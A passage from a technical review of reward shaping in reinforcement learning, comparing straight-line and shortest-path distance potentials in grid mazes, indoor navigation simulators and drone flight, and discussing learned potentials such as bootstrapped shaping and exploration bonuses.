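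Designers often use the straight-line distance anyway, because computing it requires only two pairs of coordinates. For example, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) shaped the rewards in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks, using the number of moves the agent would need to reach the nearest goal if there were no obstacles. How well this works depends on the layout. In experiments from *The Laplacian in RL* (2018), a straight-line reward clearly beat the sparse reward in a single open room. In a grid with two rooms and in a harder maze, it did much worse than a reward based on distances that reflected the walls.

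### Removing the trap with a map

The trap disappears if the potential is minus the shortest-path distance. Past the opening, each move further into the U now gives a shaping reward of −1 and each move back out gives +1. Every cell except the goal has a neighbour one move closer to the goal, so an agent that always moves to the neighbour with the highest potential can't get stuck.

The same problem exists in robot motion planning, where a robot follows the slope of a potential that attracts it to the target and repels it from obstacles. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) explains that simply combining attraction and repulsion can create local minima where the robot stops short of the target. A "navigation function" is a potential without such minima. Designers can construct one for round obstacles and some other strongly convex ones, and the robot may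 need only local measurements to follow it. But wide obstacles can still create local minima, and these constructions don't cover U-shaped obstacles, which aren't convex.

For an arbitrary layout, the designer has to search the map to find the shortest-path distances. Breadth-first search labels the goal 0, its free neighbours 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until every reachable cell has a distance. Dijkstra's algorithm does the same when moves have unequal weights. As in the corridor, these distances determine V\* and the best move in every cell, so the shaping is circular again because the designer has to solve the task first.

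*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (Singh and Makhabel, 2026) reports this problem with a 25-centimetre robot in a simulated S-shaped maze. The goal was about 2 metres from the entrance in a straight line and 4.8 metres along the route through the maze. With a straight-line reward, the agent walked towards the goal and pressed against the nearest wall. The researchers then placed ten waypoints along the known solution and rewarded the agent for passing them in order. The agent solved the maze in all of the last 100 evaluation episodes, but the reward had contained the route. The agent contributed the steering, using eight distance readings and the direction and distance of the goal.

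The circularity does less harm if the designer has a map of the training environments but wants the agent to work elsewhere. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones in 16 scenes for which they had computed the shortest-path distances in advance. They then tested the drones in eight new scenes with a depth camera but no map. At a target speed of 5 metres per second, 35% of flights succeeded after training with the straight-line reward and 68% after training with the shortest-path reward. At 9 metres per second, the rates were 0% and 44%.

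The agent can also build the map itself. The drone in *ScanDreamer* (2026) gets a progress reward based on shortest-path distances on the map it has built so far. When it discovers a wall that makes the route longer, it receives a penalty on that step, so flying into a dead end and out again earns no net positive reward. The designer doesn't need to know the route, but the drone may still enter a dead end before it has seen the back wall.

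Even the correct walking distance may not equal the number of actions left, because an agent that must turn before moving forward needs more actions when it faces the wrong way. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that the usual shortest-path distance ignores this, and uses a potential that counts the remaining actions from each combination of position and heading.

### Pushing the agent out of the trap without a map

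In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) kept the straight-line distance but changed how the agent learns from it. Their basic reward comes once, at the end of an attempt. It is 1 if the agent has reached the goal and otherwise minus the distance from its final position to the goal. This reward is not potential-based, but reaching the goal still gives the highest reward.

The trap remains, however. In the U-shaped example, an attempt that ends at (5, 4) gets −3, while one that has gone round to (7, 1) gets −4. A policy-gradient method makes attempts like the first more likely, and soon almost every attempt finishes in the dead end.

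If the designer knew where the trap was, they could make it an "anti-goal" and reward the agent for ending far from it. An attempt that misses the goal would then get

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the anti-goal).

With the anti-goal at (5, 4), ending in the trap still gives −3. Ending at (2, 1) now gives −9 + 6 = −3, so the agent loses nothing by leaving. Ending at (7, 1) gives −4 + 5 = 1, which the formula caps at 0, so the far side of the wall is now better than the trap.

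In Trott and colleagues' algorithm, Sibling Rivalry, the agent makes two attempts with the same policy, start and goal, and the final position of each becomes the anti-goal of the other. The attempt that ended closer to the goal shows where the distance reward is pulling the policy, which may be a trap. The algorithm therefore leaves that attempt out of the policy update, unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance ε of the other attempt.

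The extra reward disappears as the agent improves. When one attempt reaches the goal, the goal becomes the other attempt's anti-goal. The two distances in the formula then cancel, so if the other attempt misses, it gets approximately 0, as it would under the original task reward.

The researchers tested this in two mazes, with five training runs per method. In the first, the agent was a point moving through a 10-by-10 maze. It received its own coordinates and the goal's, but no information about the walls. With the plain distance reward, the agent always ended up in a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to reach the goal in all five runs.

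The experiments also included methods that don't use the distance as a reward. Hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended, learned to reach the goal in one of five runs. ICM, a curiosity method, rarely found the goal, and random network distillation, a related method, never did.

The second maze was U-shaped, and the agent was a simulated four-legged "ant" that also had to learn to walk. The plain distance reward failed again, and Sibling Rivalry succeeded in every run. The agent found the goal in two of five runs with ICM and in three with relabelling, though with relabelling it never reached a high success rate. Relabelling helps an agent learn about places it has already been, and the goals were all at the far end of the maze, so the agent learned little about them from its early attempts.

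The "Grid Oracle", another exploration reward, did better than ICM and random network distillation. It divides the maze into regions and rewards the agent for the number it visits in an episode. This helped the agent find the goal with slightly less experience than Sibling Rivalry needed, but it solved the mazes less consistently, since an agent can cover a lot of ground without going to the goal. The poor results of ICM and random network distillation therefore don't show that exploration rewards fail in general.

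A distance reward can also create a trap where there is no wall. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and switched them on or off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, and the agent never had to increase it to succeed. But at the start, when the agent acted almost at random, switching a pixel on usually made the picture worse. With the plain distance reward, the agent soon learned never to switch any pixels. Sibling Rivalry solved this task and relabelling solved it quickly, but ICM did not solve it.

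Sibling Rivalry, however, is sensitive to the choice of ε. In the point maze, if ε was too small, the algorithm discarded so many of the closer attempts that the agent explored without making much progress. If ε was too large, the agent went back to the top corridor. In the longest U-shaped test mazes, where almost every position on the route was farther from the goal in a straight line than the dead end was, success depended on choosing ε carefully. The method needs no map, but in the hardest cases the designer has to tune ε to the layout.

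### Comparing the two distances in the same form

Trott and colleagues gave the straight-line distance as a reward at the end of the episode, so these failures don't show how a straight-line potential performs in the form that guarantees policy invariance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that either the distance or the way the agent received it could have caused the failures.

In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) trained agents to steer a ball through a maze and found that a shortest-path reward generally worked better than a straight-line one. But the agent received the shortest-path reward for being in a cell rather than for making progress. When only every second, third or fourth cell along the route gave this reward, standard algorithms tended to settle for staying in a rewarded cell, even though the reward was based on the right distance.

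Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore put both distances into the exact potential-based form and kept everything else the same. They used two MiniGrid tasks on a 9-by-9 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening crosses the grid. LavaCrossing replaces the wall with lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode.

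The agent sees only a small patch of the grid, either 7×7 or 5×5 cells, and has no memory. The program that computes the reward uses the whole map, but only during training. Each potential is the negative of the agent's current distance to the goal divided by its starting distance, so it begins at −1. The straight-line distance is Euclidean.

The researchers trained 160 agents with PPO for three million steps each, using ten different random seeds per condition. They registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs. Every 20,000 steps, they tested each agent on 20 layouts held out of training. The main measure was the area under the curve of success rate against training time. This is the average success rate over training, so faster learning and more reliable learning both raise it.

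| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus that is not potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat both the sparse reward and the straight-line potential with either view. The evidence that it beat the sparse reward was borderline with the 7×7 view (p = 0.0499, corrected for multiple comparisons) and stronger with the 5×5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference. The last column shows the one-sided bonus, which the agents collected by moving in loops.

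Late in training, the agents with the sparse reward rarely died in the lava. When they failed, they usually ran out of time, and in 88% of those cases they had never crossed the lava. Their difficulty was finding the opening, and the shortest-path potential leads the agent there. With the 7×7 view, agents ran out of time on the near side of the lava in 23% of final test episodes under the straight-line potential and 6% under the shortest-path potential.

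A single line of lava with one opening can create a trap like the U. Suppose lava fills column 4 except for an opening in row 3, and the goal is at (7, 7). An agent at (3, 6) is 4.1 cells from the goal in a straight line but 11 moves away by the shortest path. Moving up towards the opening reduces the shortest-path distance to 10 but increases the straight-line distance to 4.5, so the straight-line potential penalises the correct move.

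### Why shaping increased deaths in lava

Both potentials led to more deaths early in training than the sparse reward did. With the 7×7 view, 22.5% of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the sparse reward, 53.3% under the straight-line potential and 28.9% under the shortest-path potential. With the 5×5 view, the figures were 18.7%, 58.2% and 43.0%.

This happens partly because terminal states have zero potential, so a step into the lava is rewarded just as a step into a pit would be. At (3, 6) in the example, the straight-line potential gives a reward of 0.49 for stepping into the lava and −0.04 for moving towards the opening. Dying is still never the better policy, but early in training the immediate reward can outweigh PPO's poor estimates of future rewards.

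This rule alone can't explain why the straight-line potential caused more deaths. Under the shortest-path potential, the same step into the lava earns even more, 0.92, while a move towards the opening earns 0.09. The difference probably comes from where the agents spent their time. The straight-line potential draws the agent up to the lava at any point along the line, while the shortest-path potential draws it along the line to the opening.

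The researchers tried to keep the agent away from the lava by lowering the potential of the cells beside it. This had almost no effect on learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. Lowering a cell's potential reduces the reward for entering it but raises the reward for leaving it, including by stepping into the lava. The agent also has to pass such cells to get through the opening.

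One could instead keep an ordinary potential at the end of an episode and give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) does this to speed up learning. According to the paper, if the only task reward comes from reaching the goal, setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode gives all attempts that miss the goal the same return, whether they end beside the goal or beside the start.

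### When the shortest-path potential did not help

On SimpleCrossing with the 7×7 view, the sparse reward worked so well that shaping had little room to help. With the 5×5 view, the straight-line potential lowered the average success rate from 0.94 to 0.82, a statistically significant drop. With the shortest-path potential, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.65, but this drop was not statistically significant because the results varied so much between runs. Seven of ten agents learned the task, and the other three never did, going round in loops until time ran out.

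Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the failures came from the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for every step. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out earned a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. They trained ten more agents with 1 added to the potential everywhere except at terminal states, which made the reward for standing still negative. Two of the ten still never learned, so the positive reward can't be the whole explanation.

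The researchers suggest another possible cause, which they didn't test. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from what the agent sees. With shaping, the critic has to predict the ordinary return minus the potential of the agent's position. But the potential depends on the whole map, so two positions that look the same through a 5×5 window can have very different potentials. In the planned test, which measured the agent's steps from the opening to the goal, the size of the view had no detectable effect on the benefit of shaping, but the estimates were imprecise.

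The experiments are limited to two small tasks and one algorithm with one group of settings. They don't separate the effect of the shaping from that of the extra map information it carries, which could be done, for example, by giving that information directly to the critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also didn't compare the potentials with Sibling Rivalry or any exploration bonus. The missing comparison with an exploration bonus matters on LavaCrossing because the agent's main problem was finding the opening, and a bonus for visiting new cells might have solved it without a map.

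## Indoor navigation in simulators that already know the shortest path

Researchers who train agents to move through homes and offices usually begin in a simulator that holds a complete 3D model of each building. A path planner can find the shortest route to any goal in that model, so the researchers can reward the agent for every metre of progress along the route. The agent receives only its camera images, and the researchers test it in buildings it has never visited.

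### Point-goal and object-goal navigation

In point-goal navigation, the agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point with known coordinates, for example 5 metres north and 10 metres east of the start. In object-goal navigation, it gets only a category name, such as "television", and has to find an object of that kind.

The two common simulators are Habitat, which uses 3D scans of real buildings, and AI2-THOR, which uses synthetic rooms. RoboTHOR, an offshoot of AI2-THOR, has 89 scenes that copy real apartments. In both simulators, the agent typically moves forward 25 centimetres at a time, turns by a fixed angle, and has to choose a "stop" action when it arrives. *ERA* (2026) describes Habitat's current object-goal benchmarks, in which the agent has at most 500 steps and must stop within 1 metre of the object. The HM3D set of buildings has six object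 categories, and the MP3D set has 21.

Besides the success rate, researchers report success weighted by path length (SPL). For one episode it is

SPL = S × l / max(l, p)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the agent's route. An agent that reaches the goal after walking twice the necessary distance scores 0.5.

### The usual training reward

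Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, used a typical reward for point-goal navigation. After each move from s to s′, the agent receives

d(s) − d(s′) − 0.01

where d is the shortest-path distance to the goal in metres. The first two terms reward progress and the third is a small time penalty. At the end of the episode, the agent also receives 2.5 × SPL.

Suppose the goal is 10 metres away and the agent takes the shortest route, with 40 forward moves and 20 turns. Without discounting, the progress terms add up to 10, the time penalty to −0.6, and the final reward is 2.5, so most of the total comes from the progress terms, which are calculated from distances. The final reward also depends on the planner, because calculating SPL requires the length of the shortest route.

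This reward is close to potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor. With the potential Φ = −d, exact shaping would give d(s) − γd(s′). Wijmans and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so this reward equals exact shaping minus a penalty on every step of 0.01 × d(s′), or 1% of the remaining distance. The guarantee of policy invariance no longer strictly applies, but the penalty also favours getting close to the goal quickly. It also cancels the small reward for standing still that Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected of causing failures in their small grids.

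The simulator computes d from the complete model of the building, which the agent never receives. Other projects also withhold such information from the agent. *ADAPT*, for example, uses its graph of positions and headings only to compute the training reward, and the policy has no access to it.

### DD-PPO

DD-PPO is a version of the PPO algorithm that spreads training over many processors. In 2019, Wijmans and colleagues used it to train an agent for 2.5 billion steps, which took 64 GPUs less than three days. At one step per second, that many steps would have taken about 80 years. An earlier study had stopped at 75 million steps, when its agents were still improving.

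The best agent had a depth camera and a sensor that gave its position and heading relative to the start. In buildings it had not seen in training, it reached the goal in 99.7% of validation episodes and 98.0% of test episodes. Its SPL was 0.969 and 0.948, so its routes were on average almost as short as the planner's. (SPL can hide some mistakes, since a detour of 1 metre on a 10-metre route still scores about 0.91.)

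Wijmans and colleagues suggest that their agent could follow the shortest path through a building without a map because it had learned regularities in the floor plans of homes and offices. To examine this, they trained an agent with the position sensor but no camera. It still reached the goal in 97.3% of validation episodes, though its SPL was only 0.729. On routes of 20 to 25 metres, its SPL was about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera. General habits were therefore enough for many short trips, but the agent relied on vision for long ones.

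The position sensor mattered even more. An agent with only a colour camera had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. Rewarding progress along the shortest path did little to help an agent that had to work out its position from images.

Wijmans and colleagues showed that an agent can learn near-optimal navigation with a shortest-path reward. They varied the network, the sensors and the training buildings but kept the reward the same, so their results don't show how much the distance term contributed.

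### What navigation agents train with in 2026

Newer agents often learn from demonstrations and then from rewards. According to *X-NavDP* (2026), most diffusion-based navigation policies, which generate a path by gradually removing noise, imitate routes from a planner that has full knowledge of the scene. The planner still provides the solution during training, now as examples to copy.

In *VLingNav*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with a large model already trained on video and language. They taught it to imitate examples from a set of 2.9 million, then used reinforcement learning guided by an expert, because imitation alone tends to keep a model from doing better than its demonstrations. The agent achieved the best results on several navigation benchmarks and worked on real robots without further training.

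Shortest-path distances are still common in that second stage. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), which follows written directions using a single colour camera, set new best results on two standard benchmarks. After imitation, it trained with the reward

−max(2, d)

where d is the shortest-path distance from the agent's last position to the goal. An attempt that ends 9 metres away gets −9, and any attempt that ends within 2 metres gets −2. This resembles the end-of-attempt reward that Trott and colleagues used, but with the walls taken into account. *WNM-3D* (2026) rewards shortest-path progress over short sequences of actions, and adds a reward for keeping to the reference route. For object-goal navigation, *LightNav-0* (2026) gives a reward at the end of the episode that combines finding the object, efficiency and progress.

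After imitation learning, an agent probably reaches the goal often enough to learn from a reward given only at the end. The demonstrations would then have dealt with the long wait for a first success, which was the original reason for shaping.

Some current systems don't train for navigation. *ERA* combines existing models for estimating depth and recognising objects without adjusting them, so it needs no navigation reward. Object-goal navigation remains harder than the point-goal task was for DD-PPO. *GLAM* (2026) reports that BSC-Nav, also from 2026, found the object in 78.5% of episodes on half of the HM3D benchmark, with an SPL of 47.7%.

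### Solving the training buildings to learn about others

The circularity objection has a good answer in these simulators. The designer knows the shortest paths in the training buildings but wants a policy for other buildings, where nobody has computed the route and there may be no map. Shaping doesn't assume the answer in that case, because it uses solved examples to train an agent for unsolved ones, much as a programmer uses labelled photographs to train a system to recognise new ones.

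DD-PPO fits this reply and also suggests that the number of solved examples matters. With the same network, adding 90 scanned buildings to the training set raised validation SPL from 0.922 to 0.956. But the drone experiments of Zhang and colleagues test the reply more directly because they compare two agents that differ only in the distance used for the reward.

The drones trained among trees and cylinders, and the test scenes had differently shaped obstacles. The table gives the success rates from 400 test flights at each speed, including those with two added safety measures:

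| Target speed | Straight-line reward | Shortest-path reward | Shortest-path and safety rewards | Both rewards and a safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 52% | 62% | 85% | 89% |
| 5 m/s | 35% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 21% | 56% | 52% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 44% | 37% | 48% |

The shortest-path reward helped at every speed even though the drones had no map of the new scenes, so they must have learned something general about getting around obstacles. But this didn't make up for not having a route, because a third or more of the flights still failed. The safety reward, which penalised flying towards an obstacle too fast, removed most of the remaining failures at 5 metres per second. The safety filter, which corrects the drone's commands during flight, removed the rest.

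With the shortest-path reward alone, the drones did slightly worse at 3 metres per second than at 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a slow drone spends longer near obstacles that can trap it.

The complete system, trained using route knowledge from simulated scenes, also worked in real places where the designers had no route. In an indoor obstacle course 15 metres long, a real drone succeeded in every flight through the two easier layouts. At 7 metres per second, it succeeded in 90% and 80% of flights through the two harder ones. It also flew more than 35 metres through a forest at an average of 7 metres per second.

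### Training without a finished map

The reply works only if someone has a complete map of the places where the agent trains. Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022), in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, call exact knowledge of the distance to the goal a strong assumption outside certain simulators. A robot learning in a real building would need the building surveyed first, and again whenever someone moved a large piece of furniture.

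*ScanDreamer* avoids this by estimating the route from the drone's own map. It counts unexplored space as free, so the estimate can be too short until the drone sees a wall. In 1,560 simulated test episodes with new layouts, the drone reached the goal 96.3% of the time. AirDreamer, a similar system with a straight-line reward and no map, reached it 59.6% of the time. The difference was greatest, 94.2% to 22.9%, when the shortest route was at least twice the straight-line distance.

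AirDreamer's failures show a familiar problem, in which the drone gets closer to the goal in a straight line but makes little progress along the shortest path. In 53% of the episodes where it ran out of time, the drone had covered more than a fifth of the straight-line distance but less than a fifth of the shortest-path distance.

But the new reward improved results only when AirDreamer also had the map. With the shortest-path reward but no map as input, its success rate fell from 59.6% to 51.6%. A version that also took the map as input, and used it when training on imagined flights, reached 90.3%. The researchers suspect that discovering a new wall changes the reward in a way that a drone without the map can't account for. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the distances in each scene stayed fixed, which may explain why the drones there could learn from those distances without a map.

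A designer can also limit the hint to the area around the goal. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), the agent moves between street-level panoramas. It reaches the goal when it comes within 100 metres, but it starts to receive smaller rewards at 200 metres. At 150 metres, it gets half the goal reward. Each panorama gives this smaller reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer, so the agent can't circle the goal to collect it repeatedly, as the bicycle did. It can still earn slightly more by taking a longer path through more panoramas.

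If an agent trains in the same building where it will work, it doesn't have to learn to navigate unfamiliar ones, and a planner can find its route from a map. The agent may still have to learn to follow that route, because a geometric planner doesn't model how the robot responds to commands or disturbances.

*Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (Luo and Cai, 2025) addresses this problem with a planner that scatters points through the free space and connects nearby points that have no obstacle between them. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the distance from each point to the goal along these connections. The agent receives a reward whenever it comes near a point with a shorter distance to the goal than any it has reached so far in the episode. Returning to an old point gives no reward, so the agent can't collect rewards by moving in loops.

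Such a reward depends on the agent's past, which a Markov decision process doesn't allow. Luo and Cai therefore add the shortest distance reached so far to the state. They also make the reward for reaching the goal much larger than for reaching an intermediate point. Otherwise the number of points on a route could matter too much, since each improvement earns the same amount however small it is.

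The researchers tested a simulated drone and ground robots in mazes, including a 3D maze of 4 × 4 × 4 rooms with only one passage from each floor to the next. Agents with this reward reached the goal from every chosen starting position. Agents with a plain distance reward, ICM curiosity or random network distillation had a success rate of zero.

A reward based on a single planned path also worked until the researchers blocked three doors, which made that path impassable. The network of points still contained other routes, and the agent using it continued to succeed almost every time.

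The comparison with curiosity is uneven because only the planner-guided agents had a reward that encoded the layout. Luo and Cai did not compare their agents with a conventional controller that follows the planned route, because they were interested in robots whose dynamics are unknown. Their simulated robots took simple velocity commands, so such a controller might have done well. The method needs a new search of the map for each goal, and Luo and Cai have not tried it on a real robot.

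### When the agent has to search first

In object-goal navigation, the planner has the object's location and goes straight to it, while the agent has to look for it, so the shortest path shows the agent where it should have gone but not how to search.

Suppose the agent stands at a junction with a television 5 metres away at the end of one of two corridors, and it can't tell which. If it chooses correctly, it earns a reward of 5 for getting closer. If it first walks 5 metres down the other corridor, it loses 5, then earns 10 by walking back and down the correct one. Without discounting, the total is 5 either way, so the distance term doesn't make searching a worse policy.

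Shaping the reward with the shortest-path distance can still interfere with learning. The agent is penalized as soon as it enters the wrong corridor, and the episode may end before it has recovered the lost reward. An agent that trains in the same building many times can avoid the penalty by remembering where the television is, but this won't help it in another building.

Maia (2023) tested this in *On-policy Object Goal Navigation with Exploration Bonuses*, a University of Ottawa thesis. The standard RoboTHOR agent receives −0.01 per step, 10 for success, and a reward equal to the decrease in its shortest-path distance to the object. Maia trained the agent for 10 million steps with and without this distance reward. In the table, easy episodes have the shortest routes to the object and hard ones the longest.

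| Success rate | With the distance term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| All validation episodes | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Easy validation episodes | 25.6% | 43.1% |
| Medium validation episodes | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Hard validation episodes | 6.1% | 2.5% |

Removing the distance term narrowed the gap between training and validation from 10.2 to 6.5 percentage points. The agent also learned to find more kinds of object. With the term, it found televisions and house plants in about 60% of validation episodes and hardly anything else. Removing the term lowered success on those two to about 45% but raised it from 2% to 24% on basketballs and from 5% to 21% on garbage cans.

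These results are consistent with the idea that the distance term encourages memorising. But removing the term also cut success on the hard episodes by more than half, because without it the agent rarely finds a distant object by chance.

The overall difference of 2.3 points is small, and Maia reports only one result per setting. In a longer comparison of 50 million steps, the original agent succeeded in 12.1% of validation episodes and an agent without the distance term in 20.0%. But the second agent also had no depth camera and used a slightly different version of PPO, so the reward may not account for the whole gain. The original agent also still had room to improve at 50 million steps. The version on the challenge's public leaderboard kept the distance term, trained for 170 million steps and succeeded in 35.1% of validation episodes.

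Training agents in more buildings may reduce memorisation even if the reward keeps its distance term. On the RoboTHOR test set, Maia lists a success rate of 47% for one agent and 65% for a similar agent first trained on a much larger set of computer-generated houses.

Madhavan and colleagues based the reward on knowledge about objects rather than the shortest path. In AI2-THOR, their agent receives part of the goal reward for seeing the target or a large object often found near it, such as a table when the target is a mug. The reward increases as the agent approaches the object. The agent can estimate its distance from a depth image, or judge its approach from how much larger the object has become in the camera image. Neither method requires a map or the target's location.

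Experiments compared this with a plain reward for success and a step penalty, using four existing navigation models and five runs of each. For the best model, the depth-based reward raised the success rate from 65.5% to 77.1%. When the target was at least five steps away, the rate rose from 52.3% to 69.2%. For two weaker models, it slightly lowered overall success, though the version based on apparent size raised it.

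However, the routes became longer. With the depth-based reward, the best model found more targets, but its SPL fell from 24.4% to 15.0%. Madhavan and colleagues think this is because the agent now explores the area around related objects before heading for the target.

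## Potentials learned from experience or taken from other sources

Shortest-path rewards work in simulators because someone has already mapped the training buildings. Without a map, the agent can learn the potential from its own experience, or the designer can take it from a simpler version of the task, related tasks, or a model trained on other data. Whether this avoids having to know the solution before building the potential depends on what information about the goal each source already contains.

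### The agent's own value estimate as the potential

Adamczyk and colleagues replace V\*, which nobody knows, with the agent's current estimate of it. In their method, bootstrapped reward shaping, the potential is

Φ(s) = η V(s), where V(s) = max Q(s, a).

The maximum is over the actions a, and η is a number that sets the strength of the shaping. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). With the shaping reward γηV(s′) − ηV(s), the target becomes

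r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s).

To see where this leads, suppose the values have settled, so that further updates leave them unchanged. Then Q(s, a) equals the average of this target. Taking the best action in s and moving ηV(s) to the other side gives

(1 + η)V(s) = max E[ r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the original task, with (1 + η)V in the place of V\*. So V settles at V\*/(1 + η), and the potential settles at

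Φ(s) = η/(1 + η) × V\*(s).

(The printed theorem has 1 in the numerator where the proof has η. With η = 0 there is no shaping, so the potential must be zero, which only the proof's version gives.) The potential is therefore a fixed fraction of V\*, and the best action in each state stays the same.

The values may never settle, however. With a fixed potential, a wrong estimate doesn't affect the reward. Here it does. Suppose V(s′) is too high by e and V(s) is too low by e. The target is then wrong by γ(1 + η)e + ηe. For positive η, every update is certain to shrink the largest error only if

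γ(1 + η) + η < 1, which means η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence under this condition and also for η between −1 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is about 0.005.

| η, with γ = 0.99 | Potential if the values settle | Most that one update can multiply the largest error by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5% of V\* | just under 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% of V\* | 1.99 |
| 1 | 50% of V\* | 2.98 |
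| 2 | 67% of V\* | 4.97 |
| 10 | 91% of V\* | 20.89 |

There is therefore almost no shaping within the proven range. The last column is a worst case, so larger values of η may still work.

In a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, the best η was about three times the proven limit of 0.11 and made the values settle in roughly 20% fewer updates. But this experiment involved no exploration, because each update recalculated the value of every state from known moves and rewards.

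### Results on 40 Atari games

Adamczyk and colleagues also added the shaping to DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. They used γ = 0.99, tried six values of η from 0.5 to 10, and ran each setting five times. The best value overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit. Negative values, which the proof allows, did worse than even η = 10.

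For each game, the researchers picked the η with the highest average score and compared it with plain DQN. The score rose by more than 10% in 21 games, and more than doubled in five of those. It fell in six games. Across all games, the median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level.

Choosing the best η for each game favours the method, because the highest of six noisy averages will often beat a single baseline average even if shaping has no effect. It would be fairer to choose η on one set of runs and measure the gain on another. The finding that η near 2 worked best overall is less open to this objection because it uses one value for all the games.

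It is also unclear how much of the gain came from guidance. Consider a simpler algorithm that learns only V(s), the value of each state under the current policy. With bootstrapped shaping, each correction is proportional to

r + (1 + η)[γV(s′) − V(s)] = (1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

This is the ordinary correction with every reward divided by 1 + η and the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η. With η = 2, shaping triples the learning rate and shrinks the rewards to a third. Algorithms that learn Q-values have an extra term that depends on the differences in value between actions, so the match isn't exact for DQN. Still, all the Atari agents had the same learning rate, and the experiments don't show what plain DQN would have achieved with a higher one.

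### Before the first reward

If the only reward is at the goal and the table starts at zero, V is zero everywhere until the agent first reaches the goal. The potential is then zero too, and the agent follows the same random walk as before. A neural network with random starting weights gives nonzero estimates, but they contain no information about the goal.

Even after the first success, the shaping has a limited effect. In a corridor with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and η = 1, the first success raises the value of the final move to 0.1. On the second success, the value of the move before it rises to 0.009 without shaping and 0.018 with it. Shaping doubles the increase, but learning still spreads back only one move per success.

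Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, found that two earlier methods that learn an extra reward during training have nothing to learn from if every attempt has returned zero. One method adjusts the extra reward in whatever direction increases the agent's task return. The other ranks past attempts by their return and fits a reward that agrees with the ranking.

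Their own method, ExploRS, therefore adds a learned reward of this kind and an exploration bonus to the task reward. The bonus is λ/√N(s), where λ is a constant and N(s) grows with the number of visits to s, or to a group of states that the designer counts as one. The agent can earn the bonus before it has ever succeeded at the task, and the bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a state.

Devidze and colleagues analyse a chain in which the agent starts in the middle, with the goal n₁ moves to the right and a worthless ending n₂ moves to the left. They calculate how many steps a simplified agent needs to learn the best policy:

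| Added reward | Steps needed | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exponential in n₁ | More than 500,000 |
| Learned reward only | Exponential in n₁ | More than 500,000 |
| Bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | At most 62 |

The learned reward doesn't improve the bound on its own, but it cuts the total by a factor of 20 once the bonus has brought the agent to the goal. But the exponential figures depend on the simplified agent. As in the corridor, an agent that made a new random choice at every step would reach the goal in polynomial time.

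In experiments on a chain, a grid with four rooms, and a line where the agent had to fetch the right key first, combining a learned reward with a bonus worked better than using either alone. When the researchers added a reward of 0.01 that the agent could collect without completing the task, agents trained with a learned reward but no bonus tended to pursue the distracting reward instead, and in the key task they did worse than agents given no added reward. All three tasks were small, and the researchers have yet to test the method on more complex ones.

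*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets the first successes from expert demonstrations instead. It also uses the agent's value estimate as the potential, here for agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. When rewards are sparse, failures far outnumber successes, so the estimates tend to be too low. To counter this, training penalises underestimates slightly more than overestimates.

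On simulated robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, the original planning algorithm, which used neither demonstrations nor shaping, failed every time. Adding demonstrations alone helped, and SLOPE did better still. After about an hour of training on a real arm, SLOPE grasped a cube in 65% of trials, compared with 35% for the method with demonstrations but no shaping.

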